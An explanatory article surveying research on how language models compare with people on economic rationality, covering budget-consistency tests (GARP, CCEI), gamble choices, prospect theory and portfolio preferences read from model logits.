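# Are Language Models More or Less Rational Than Humans in Behavioral Economics Experiments?

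## How a language model is tested as an economic subject

Behavioral economics studies how people actually make choices, such as which gamble to take, what to buy on a budget, or whether to keep money or give it to a stranger. In a typical experiment, the subject reads a short description of some options and picks one. Researchers can give a language model the same description, since it also takes in text and produces an answer. Since about 2022, they have done this with many of the field's best-known experiments to learn whether models choose more or less rationally than people. Their published answers conflict, largely because researchers define "rational" differently.

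A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, human ratings, and tasks whose solutions a computer can check. A conversational model is a post-trained model that answers directly, while a reasoning model has been trained further to write out a long chain of working before it answers. This difference matters for economic choices because Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on gambles and found that the models fell into two groups, roughly conversational and reasoning.

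### Origins

The practice began with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) treated it as a participant in psychology experiments, starting with 12 short written scenarios. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken, politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The combination cannot be more likely than bank teller alone, but people tend to pick it, and so did GPT-3. The model answered six of the 12 correctly, and its six mistakes were all ones that people commonly make. Binz and Schulz then gave it more than 13,000 choices between gambles. The largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller versions did no better than chance.

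Economic theory has long used an idealized rational agent, *homo economicus*, to work out what would happen in a given situation. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) proposed using language models in a similar way, as rough computational models of people, and named them *homo silicus*. Running several classic experiments on GPT-3 cost about $50, which made it attractive to try a study on a model before paying human subjects. A model that makes human mistakes is a success for this purpose, although the same mistakes count against it in a test of rationality.

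### One trial, step by step

The experiment by Ge and colleagues shows how a trial works. The prompt has three parts. An opening line tells the model that it will see two options with different payoffs and uncertainties. An instruction asks for "A" or "B" only (other versions also ask for a sentence of explanation or a brief mathematical one). Then come the options, for example:

- Option A: $5,000 with probability 0.80, otherwise nothing.
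- Option B: $3,500 for certain.

A single answer of "A" is weak evidence, because most models answer with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable continuation, so the same prompt gives essentially the same answer each time. At temperature 1 it draws continuations in proportion to their probabilities. Ge and colleagues used temperature 1 and sent each prompt ten times. They excluded replies with no valid choice and computed a choice rate from the rest, so seven A's out of ten valid answers would give a rate of 0.7.

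They then changed one thing at a time, swapping the order of the options, turning the gains into losses, asking for a different kind of explanation, or replacing the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. These changes turned three basic pairs of gambles into 324 questions per model, which produced 3,240 answers.

Other experiments have the same basic structure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, told GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at stated exchange rates. Each run had 25 such decisions, and they repeated it 100 times for each kind of good. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used games with another player, and asked for the next move in prompts that stated the rules and listed both players' earlier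 moves.

Researchers have no agreed protocol for testing a language model as an economic subject. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 published studies. Five ran their models at temperature 1 and three at temperature 0, and only four reported how many answers they had thrown out as invalid. Such details can change the result. When Wang and colleagues put all 25 budget decisions into one prompt instead of asking for them one at a time, two small models became less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed as consistent as before.

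### What the answers are compared with

A choice rate of 0.7 is neither rational nor irrational until there is something to compare it with. Researchers use three benchmarks.

The payoff maximizer is the textbook agent that always picks the option with the highest expected money payoff to itself. Expected value is the average payoff of a gamble, found by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Option A above has an expected value of 0.80 × $5,000 = $4,000, and option B is worth $3,500, so the payoff maximizer always takes A. If both options are losses, it always takes B. This benchmark requires only arithmetic, not data, but it treats small and large mistakes alike. Another pair used by Ge and colleagues offers $100 with probability 0.33 or $96 with probability 0.34. The expected values are $33.00 and $32.64, so a model that picks the second gives up only $0.36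 on average, but the benchmark counts this the same as giving up $500. Binz and Schulz avoided this by scoring regret, the expected value of the best option minus that of the chosen one, so that larger expected losses count more.

A human sample shows how people answer the questions put to the model. The best kind is a matched sample, in which people see the same options in nearly the same words. Ge and colleagues recruited 360 Americans through an online platform, and Chen and colleagues recruited 347. Affonso instead took the human figures from earlier publications, so the comparison is less exact. The human cooperation rate of about 37 per cent comes from games played once, whereas the models played the same partner for ten rounds and so had a reason to build trust. Even a matched sample describes people only on the questions asked. Ge and colleagues think their pairs of gambles made people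 depart especially strongly from expected value, so people would probably follow it more closely on an ordinary mix of gambles.

Comparing a language model with a random chooser helps show whether a test is hard enough to be informative, since a high score could just mean that the test is easy to pass. When each question has two options, random choice gets half of them right on average. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 agents that divided their points at random, and all four language models they tested scored significantly higher on consistency than these agents did.

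### Four meanings of "rational"

All four meanings can be expressed with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The chooser picks the option with the highest number, or the highest average number when there is risk.

*Consistency* requires only that some single utility function could produce all of a chooser's decisions. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money received, and they can choose between a sure $3,500 and an 80 per cent chance of $5,000. The sure amount has a utility of about 59.2, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.80 × 70.7, or about 56.6. This person always takes the sure amount, which is perfectly consistent but gives up $500 in expected value each time. Budget experiments usually test consistency with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

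*Value maximization* is the stricter demand that the chooser always take the option with the highest expected value. The square-root chooser fails it.

*Insensitivity to wording* means that describing the same options differently should not change the choice. Psychologists call it a framing effect when it does. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known pair of questions from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one, the subject receives $1,000 and chooses between an even chance of $1,000 more and a sure $500 more. In the other, the subject receives $2,000 and chooses between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second. Every option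 is worth $1,500 on average, so people who switch still maximize expected value even though the wording changed their choice. A random chooser picks each option half the time under any wording, so it looks stable, but it also turns down the better gamble half the time. For this reason, Ge and colleagues also report decisiveness, which measures how far choice rates are from one half.

*Self-interest* means maximizing one's own payoff and ignoring everyone else's. Someone who always splits $10 evenly with a stranger fails this test. The same person may still be entirely consistent, take the best gamble whenever no one else is involved, and never be swayed by a change of wording. Economists say such a person has other-regarding preferences, which give weight to what others receive.

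The payoff maximizer passes all four tests, which may be why papers switch so easily between meanings of "rational." Real choosers can pass some tests and fail others, so whether they count as rational depends on the paper. Ge and colleagues measure rationality by closeness to the payoff maximizer, so taking the sure $3,500 counts against a model. Bini and colleagues call preferences rational if they fit expected utility theory, which allows any utility function, so that choice alone doesn't count against a model. They also require rational beliefs, meaning that the chooser revises probabilities correctly when new information arrives. They sort answers into three groups: rational, wrong in the way most people are wrong, and wrong in some other way. A model with many answers in the third group can be less rational than people without resembling them.

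Satisficing means taking the first option that meets a threshold of "good enough" instead of searching for the best one. Whether that is a failure depends on how much time, effort or money further searching would take.

### Payment, sampling and memorization

Experimental economists usually pay subjects according to what they choose, so a careless answer can lose them money. Models are rarely offered payment, and any offer would be imaginary. Of the 12 studies that Wang and colleagues compared, four described an imaginary payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for some tasks. The best direct evidence on whether this matters is *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), which gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers or solving small sudokus, with 20 runs per task. Promising money for correct answers had no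 detectable effect on performance. The models already scored 100 per cent on addition, so they could not improve there, but they averaged only 25 per cent on sudoku. The result suggests that leaving out a promise of payment does not hold models back on such tasks. It is less informative about gambles and gifts, where there is no correct answer and the open question is whether a model treats "you receive $500" as a gain to itself. Human subjects sometimes make hypothetical choices too. Those in the study by Ge and colleagues earned about $24 an hour and presumably could not actually lose $5,000.

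Unlike answers from a hundred people, a hundred answers from one model are repeated measurements of a single subject, a difficulty that Horton raised at the outset. More answers do give a more precise estimate of that model's choice rate. With ten, the standard error can reach 16 percentage points, though Ge and colleagues tried 50 and saw little change in their results. But more answers from one model don't show how other models behave, and models from one developer may share much of their training, so even 25 models are fewer than 25 independent subjects. Choice rates also mean different things for people and models. If 70 per cent of people choose A, the group may consist of people who would always choose A and people who would always choose B, whereas a model that chooses A 70 per cent of the time is giving inconsistent answers. Ge and colleagues report that models are more decisive than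 their human pool, and part of that gap may come from pooling people who disagree.

Horton assigned the model roles to get around the problem that one model is a single subject. GPT-3 chose selfishly when told that it cared only about its own payoff, and chose equal splits when told to care about equality. Assigning roles produces varied choices, which is useful for simulating a population, but those choices show how well the model follows a role, not what it does without one.

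The last problem is that the classic experiments, and decades of commentary on them, are very probably in the pretraining text. A model may give the famous answer because the question was in its training data. Binz and Schulz found signs of this in GPT-3. It solved a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, which most people get wrong, but failed when they listed the same cards in a different order. Horton checked for memorization by asking GPT-3 for the results of one of the replicated experiments. For four of the games, it gave 59, 57, 43 and 16 per cent, but the true figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52. GPT-3 could not recite the data, though it might still have absorbed the general finding.

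Researchers now try to write questions that no model has seen. Chen and colleagues generated their prices at random, and Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them. New numbers prevent word-for-word recall, but they do not stop a model from recognizing the type of problem. Affonso presented the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of cooperation and betrayal, and labeled its two moves only "Option J" and "Option F". In the published examples of their reasoning, the models still wrote about cooperating and defecting, words that do not appear in the sample prompt. Recognizing the game could push a model toward what people usually do or toward what theory says they ought to do, since the literature covers both.

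## Consistency with a single set of preferences in budget allocation

Someone can love tomatoes, avoid all risk or give every point to a stranger and still be consistent, as long as a single utility function could account for all their choices. Economists can't observe a utility function directly, so they infer it from what people buy, an approach called revealed preference. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they presumably like the chosen bundle at least as much. Budget experiments suit this reasoning because with each purchase, the buyer turns down many other bundles they could have bought with the same points.

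### How purchases can contradict each other

Suppose a subject has 100 points to spend on goods A and B, and makes these two purchases:

| Prices per unit | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other bundle at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costs 1, B costs 2 | X: 20 of A, 40 of B | 100 | 80 |
| A costs 2, B costs 1 | Y: 40 of A, 20 of B | 100 | 80 |

When the subject bought X, Y would have cost only 80 points. The subject could have bought Y and still had 20 points to spend, so buying X implies a strict preference for X over Y. But when the subject bought Y, X would have cost only 80 points, which implies a strict preference for Y over X. No utility function can rank each bundle above the other. The contradiction arose because the subject bought more of whichever good was more expensive.

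GARP applies the same reasoning to chains of purchases. If a subject buys X when Y is affordable, and buys Y when Z is affordable, the subject has revealed a preference for X over Z without choosing between them. Buying Z when X would cost strictly less than the budget then violates GARP. With two goods, every violation includes a pair of purchases that contradict each other, but with three or more, a longer chain of purchases can be inconsistent even when no two of them conflict.

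In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP captures everything consistency requires of budget choices. By his theorem, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the amount of each good could have produced all of them. The theorem also turns the question into arithmetic. Give each purchase a utility level u and a positive number λ, which stands for the value of one extra point at that moment. For every two purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy:

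u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − budget at t)

In the example, this means that u(Y) − u(X) ≤ −20λ(X) and u(X) − u(Y) ≤ −20λ(Y). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −20 × (λ(X) + λ(Y)), which is impossible when both λ's are positive. When suitable numbers exist, they are enough to construct a utility function. The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, not that the subject has it in mind or calculates anything with it.

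People who make dozens of budget choices usually violate GARP somewhere, so researchers also measure how severe the violations are. The standard score is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest proportion of each budget at which all violations disappear. In the example, the budget is 100 points and the other bundle costs 80. At 90 per cent of the budget, the other bundle is still strictly cheaper, so the contradiction remains. At 80 per cent, the other bundle costs exactly the reduced budget, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 0.80. A perfectly consistent subject scores 1.

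Inconsistency can also cost money. A trader who knew the subject's habits could buy Y for 80 at the first set of prices and sell it to the subject for 100 at the second, then do the reverse with X. The trader would gain 40 of the 200 points the subject spends. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes indices built on this idea and points out that they avoid a quirk of the CCEI, which can equal 1 despite a violation if one bundle costs exactly the budget from another decision. Drawing prices at random makes such ties practically impossible.

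CCEI scores are comparable only between similar tests, since more decisions give a subject more chances to choose inconsistently. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) analyzed data on 154 people who each made 50 budget choices. Only 20 passed GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. In earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues reviewed, people's scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with an average of 0.918.

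### GPT-3.5 Turbo and people

The first budget test of a language model is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the early days of ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues asked the model to divide points between two risky assets, between money today and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. They set the temperature to 0 and first checked that the model could answer questions about the rules. They also randomly assigned 347 people to this standard version or to one of two variations.

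One variation restated the prices. Instead of being told how many units one point would buy, subjects learned how many points one unit cost, which left every affordable bundle unchanged. The other replaced the free choice of amounts with a list of 11 options from the same budget line. The average CCEIs were:

| Domain | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, restated prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
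|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in all four domains, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs in each domain had no violations. The gap in average scores was small because people also scored close to 1. The test could still detect careless choices, since 99.9 per cent of the subjects Chen and colleagues simulated picking points on each budget line at random violated GARP.

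GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the original format, but both variations made it much less consistent. With restated prices, 88 per cent of its runs in the sharing domain scored below 0.9, and it tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive, the same mistake as in the worked example. People also became less consistent in both variations, but by less.

### Newer models

Larger models have since overcome at least one of these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original experiment, repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000, higher than the people in the original experiment. Two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored between 0.953 and 0.994. Making the models choose from a list of 21 options, instead of naming any amount, did not significantly change the large models'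 scores, but in the risk task Llama's score fell from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen's from 0.980 to 0.902. Putting all 25 decisions in one prompt lowered the small models' scores even more, and Qwen's fell to 0.739 in the risk task. The main conditions did not include restated prices, so these results do not show whether larger models have overcome that problem too.

Telling the models to act as a person of a certain age, sex or occupation had no significant effect on their consistency. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reported that roles did affect OpenAI's o1-mini, which averaged 0.13 as a biotechnology expert and 0.30 as an economist. But these figures are hard to trust, because the paper wrongly gives GPT-3.5's average as 0.873, when Chen and colleagues measured at least 0.997 in every domain.

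The scores from *PyGAAMAS*, a software project hosted by a French research laboratory, may reflect an error in the calculation. The project ran a 25-round investment task on several models from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.0, while one version of DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. The project's documentation describes the "prices" as the return on each point invested, but treats them as costs when it calculates the CCEI. If the code does the same, an investor who always put everything into the asset with the higher return would appear to buy the more expensive good every time and would fail the consistency test, while one who ignored the returns and always invested 50 points in each asset would score 1.0.

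Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, extended the method beyond money and groceries to moral questions. He gave nearly 40 models the same questions repeatedly, each time with a different but overlapping set of possible answers. At least one model from each major provider came close to consistency with a single set of preferences.

A model that chooses consistently within one kind of task can still contradict itself across two kinds. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models saw 28 pairs of gambles, each pairing a safer gamble for a modest prize with a riskier one for a large prize. They often chose the safer gamble but, in a separate session, put a higher value on the riskier one. The disagreement persisted at the highest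 reasoning settings. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s. If the models had a single stable ranking of the gambles, their choices and valuations should favor the same one, so these 2026 models do not have a ranking that holds across both tasks.

### Simple rules that pass GARP

A high CCEI is also weak evidence that a model is optimizing anything, because very simple rules get a perfect score. One such rule is to spend half the budget on each good. With 100 points, a subject following this rule buys 50 of A and 25 of B when A costs 1 point and B costs 2. When the prices switch, the subject buys 25 of A and 50 of B. These choices don't contradict each other, because each bundle would have cost 125 points when the subject bought the other.

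A subject who always spends half the budget on each good can never make inconsistent choices, because this rule maximizes the same utility function at all prices: the amount of A times the amount of B. If a subject spends s of 100 points on A and the rest on B, the amounts are s divided by A's price and 100 − s divided by B's price. Their product is s × (100 − s) divided by the product of the prices, which is largest when s is 50, whatever the prices are.

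Always buying equal quantities passes too, because it gives the same bundles as maximizing the smaller of the two amounts. Spending everything on the cheaper good also passes, because it maximizes the total number of units. The random choosers in the power test show that GARP detects erratic behavior, but the test cannot distinguish someone who weighs up every bundle from someone who applies one of these fixed formulas.

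Chen and colleagues considered a related worry, that GPT-3.5 might keep choosing from the same small area of the budget line. They checked whether it bought relatively less of a good when that good's relative price rose. On a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, GPT-3.5's average was between −0.951 and −0.992, and people's was between −0.673 and −0.826. This rules out the possibility that GPT-3.5 always bought equal quantities, since those wouldn't change with prices. But always spending half the budget on each good would score exactly −1.

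The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices are more informative. Their two main parameters are the weight on one good relative to the other and a curvature that governs how strongly purchases shift toward the cheaper good. Across the four domains, GPT-3.5's weights were between 0.501 and 0.512, where 0.5 means equal weight. Its curvature was between 0.466 and 0.520. Spending half the budget on each good would give a curvature of 0, so GPT-3.5 did shift its spending toward the cheaper good.

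These numbers are close to what another simple rule would produce. Suppose a subject divides the points in proportion to the exchange rates, so that if a point buys two units of A or one unit of B, two-thirds of the points go to A. This gives the same choices as maximizing the square root of A plus the square root of B, for which the weight and curvature are both exactly 0.5. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 used this rule, since a subject who really had square-root preferences would buy the same bundles. A general-purpose rule is plausible because GPT-3.5's estimates barely changed between domains, while people's estimates did change. Their curvature was 0.330 for sharing and 0.981 for money over time, and they put a weight of 0.735 on their own payoff when sharing with a stranger, compared with GPT-3.5's 0.512.

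Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have relied on common phrases from its training text when the format was unfamiliar, such as "50-50 split" for restated prices and "all or nothing" for the list of options. But a strict 50-50 split cannot explain the low scores, because it satisfies GARP whether the model splits the points or the goods. GPT-3.5 must have been switching between rules, misreading the prices or making arithmetic errors.

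### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Budget tests show only the final choice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tried to measure how strongly a model favors each option. They tested 12 models available in June 2026. Seven, from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, were open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The model had to answer with a single letter, and in the main experiment no model wrote out any reasoning first.

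Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word or word fragment. At temperature 1, the odds between two answers depend only on the gap between their logits. If the logit for "A" is 2 higher than the logit for "B", the model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to answer "A". Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to model human choice, with utilities in place of logits. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the open-weight models' logits directly. For the proprietary models, they mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times and estimated the odds from the answers.

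The match between the formulas is purely mathematical, so it would hold even for a model that always answered "A". Calling the logits utilities is useful only if they follow the portfolios instead of the letters, and stay stable from one prompt to the next. Buchanan and Foster used six tests to find out, scoring each from 0 to 1:

| Test | Requirement | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
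| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely to win | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | A model that favors P over Q and Q over R also favors P over R | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | If a portfolio gradually goes from worse than another to better, the odds pass through even | 1.000 for all |
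| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did very well on the tests that concern the investments. All 12 favored a portfolio that was better on both return and risk. Eleven scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, meaning its choices contradicted each other much more often.

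The models did badly when the change was irrelevant. Given two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 models picked the same letter nearly every time. This is harmless in itself, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. However, the high transitivity scores come from averaging over both orders of the options, which cancels out any preference for a position. Buchanan and Foster also counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14 per cent of pairs with a real trade-off between return and risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs that the model valued about equally. An investor who asks only once could therefore get a recommendation that depends on which portfolio came first.

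Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the original two often changed the odds of a model choosing one of those two over the other. Google's Gemma 4 had an average independence score of 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, which corresponds to a factor of less than 1.2. This gap doesn't mean that Llama is far more rational, because Gemma's logits responded about 40 times as strongly to differences between portfolios, so the same proportional disturbance moves its odds much further. Buchanan and Foster later trained three copies of Llama that differed only in how strongly their logits responded. Quadrupling the strength cut the independence score from 0.95 to 0.50. A big change in the odds may also leave the favorite the same, and the models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences.

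Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the formula:

utility = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means that the model gives up some expected return to avoid risk, which is compatible with consistent preferences. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3. For example, the formula ranks a portfolio with a 14 per cent return and a standard deviation of 35 above one with an 8 per cent return and a standard deviation of 20 if β is below about 0.0063, so Qwen would recommend the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

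These attitudes depend partly on the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster put the same information into a compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, almost the same as Gemma 4's. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which took it from one of the most cautious models to almost indifferent to risk. Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 4 changed little. The finding that the models are risk averse held for every wording of the prompt, but the ranking of models by caution changed.

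Reasoning did not remove the preference for a position either. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the small open-weight models to explain their thinking before answering, the preference became stronger in all four. These were conversational models told to reason, so the result may not apply to models trained specifically to reason.

Finally, they tried to give Llama 3.1 8B a risk attitude of their choosing. They picked a target β, calculated the odds it implied for thousands of pairs of portfolios, and adjusted the model's weights until its own odds matched. On pairs the model had not seen in training, its β was close enough to the target for practical purposes: 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045.

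Training the model to have the right attitude to risk was not enough to make it ignore irrelevant changes. An earlier version of the training, aimed mainly at risk attitude, produced a nearly risk-neutral model that scored only 0.61 on reflexivity and 0.36 on independence. Buchanan and Foster had to add separate penalties for reacting to the position of an option or to a worse third portfolio, which raised the scores to 0.99 and 0.95. The training and testing used only portfolio choices, so they don't show that the model would have the same attitude to risk in insurance or medical decisions.

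### Consistency as a test and a training signal

Andrews proposes using results such as Afriat's theorem to test and train AI systems. A consistency check needs only the model's own answers, whereas most training signals need someone to supply a correct answer or judge quality. Developers could therefore generate unlimited budget problems, calculate the CCEI and train the model to bring its score closer to 1. Because GARP is necessary and sufficient, a model that passes has met every requirement that utility maximization places on those choices, although new choices could still reveal a violation.

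He applies the same idea to beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance of rain and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets would cost $1.20 and return exactly $1, a guaranteed loss of 20 cents. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets guarantees a loss. The size of the guaranteed loss can serve as a training penalty. Another test checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could together explain a series of investments. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to language models.

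The proposal is theoretical and includes no training experiment. In related work, Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial shoppers who satisfied GARP, which made it better at predicting what real consumers would buy. This is evidence that GARP contains useful information about people, but it does not show that such training would make a language model a better decision maker.

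Andrews also recommends harder tests than researchers have used so far. Two goods and 25 budgets leave few opportunities for contradiction, and language models can easily answer questions about many goods and thousands of budgets. He would describe the same problem in several ways and count any disagreement between the answers as a violation. GPT-3.5 would have done much worse under that rule, because its choices under the standard and restated prices would have counted toward a single score.

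A model with a perfect score can still make bad choices because, as Andrews stresses, it can satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and utility function are both terrible. For example, a financial assistant that always put a client's entire savings into the same risky asset would have a CCEI of 1, so training on consistency alone would not correct this behavior.

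## Expected-value maximization in choices between gambles

A person can choose consistently while taking almost any amount of risk. Suppose the choice is between a sure $65 and a 70 per cent chance of $100, otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected value of $70, so someone who maximizes expected payoff takes it. Someone whose utility is the square root of the money takes the $65, because its utility is about 8.06 and the gamble's expected utility is 0.70 × 10 = 7.

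The same person would prefer any sure amount above $49 to the gamble, since the square root of 49 is also 7. Economists call $49 this person's certainty equivalent. Someone whose certainty equivalent equals the gamble's expected value, here $70, is risk neutral, and someone with a lower one is risk averse.

The usual argument for maximizing expected value is that it earns the most in the long run, because good and bad luck average out over thousands of gambles. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes it as the optimal policy for repeated play. The argument is weaker for a choice that someone faces only once, such as where to put their life savings. Expected utility theory allows for this by assuming that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, which also explains why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected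 value. A model that fails to maximize expected value may therefore be making mistakes, or it may just be risk averse, as all 12 models were in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment.

### Prospect theory

People depart from expected utility theory too, and the best-known description of how they do so is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. It treats outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, instead of as total wealth. The version that Ge and colleagues describe has three formulas. One gives the subjective value of an amount of money x:

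v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^σ for losses

When σ is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. λ measures loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) use the standard human estimates of about 0.88 for σ and 2.25 for λ as a benchmark. With those values, someone would accept a 50-50 gamble that risks losing $10 only if the possible gain were at least about $25.

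Another formula converts a stated probability p into the weight it receives in the decision:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get more weight than their actual size and large ones get less. At γ = 0.79, a 10 per cent chance counts as about 15 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance as about 64 per cent. A gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has the overall value U = w(p) × v(x).

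The last formula allows for inconsistent answers:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

Here β measures decisiveness. At β = 0 the chooser picks each option half the time, and at very high values the chooser always takes the option with the higher U. The payoff maximizer has σ, λ and γ equal to 1 and a very high β.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

The experiment by Ge and colleagues used three pairs of gambles:

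| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 with probability 0.33 | $96 with probability 0.34 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| $5,000 with probability 0.80 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| $7 with probability 0.10 | $4 with probability 0.20 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

The payoff maximizer chooses A, A and B. When the amounts are losses, it chooses B, B and A. Ge and colleagues calculated how often each of the 20 models, and the 360 people as a group, chose A in each version of each question. They then correlated these rates with the payoff maximizer's choices. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in pattern, and 0 means no relationship.

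The three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.86 and 1.0 with the payoff maximizer. The four leading conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were all below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14. By this measure, both groups of models were more rational than people.

Correlation can overstate how reliably a model chooses the better option. A model that chose the better option only 60 per cent of the time on every question would still correlate perfectly with the payoff maximizer. Ge and colleagues therefore also calculated the average squared difference between choice rates, which usually led to the same conclusions.

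The conversational models were less rational than the reasoning models, but their choices did not closely match people's. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human group was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the conversational models' departures from expected value therefore had causes other than the usual human biases.

### Learning the odds from past payoffs

In most of the questions, the models saw lists of past payoffs instead of probabilities and had to estimate each gamble's value from them. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they are told them. Ge and colleagues call their version of this difference the description-history gap, because the models read a finished list instead of trying the gambles themselves.

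All seven leading models moved away from the payoff maximizer when they saw histories, whereas people moved closer to it. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more, and the conversational models changed a lot and became more like people. Smaller open-weight models had large gaps even when their developers had trained them to reason.

A likely difficulty is that the model has to count or average the payoffs before it can compare the options, which is hard to do without writing anything down. The length of the lists was not the obstacle, since even 100 payoffs take up a tiny part of the text these models can read at once, and many models did better with 100 than with 20.

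Chance may also account for some of the drop. Ge and colleagues drew the histories at random, and in 20 draws the gamble worth $33.00 can easily look worse than the one worth $32.64. Even a chooser with perfect arithmetic would then pick the wrong gamble. But all the models faced the same difficulty, so it can't explain why the conversational models moved so much further.

### Asking for an explanation

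In the same experiment, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the payoff maximizer. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation often helped less, especially with conversational models. Either request made Claude Haiku 4.5 less rational. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models hardly changed, while two larger open-weight reasoning models changed markedly when asked for a mathematical explanation.

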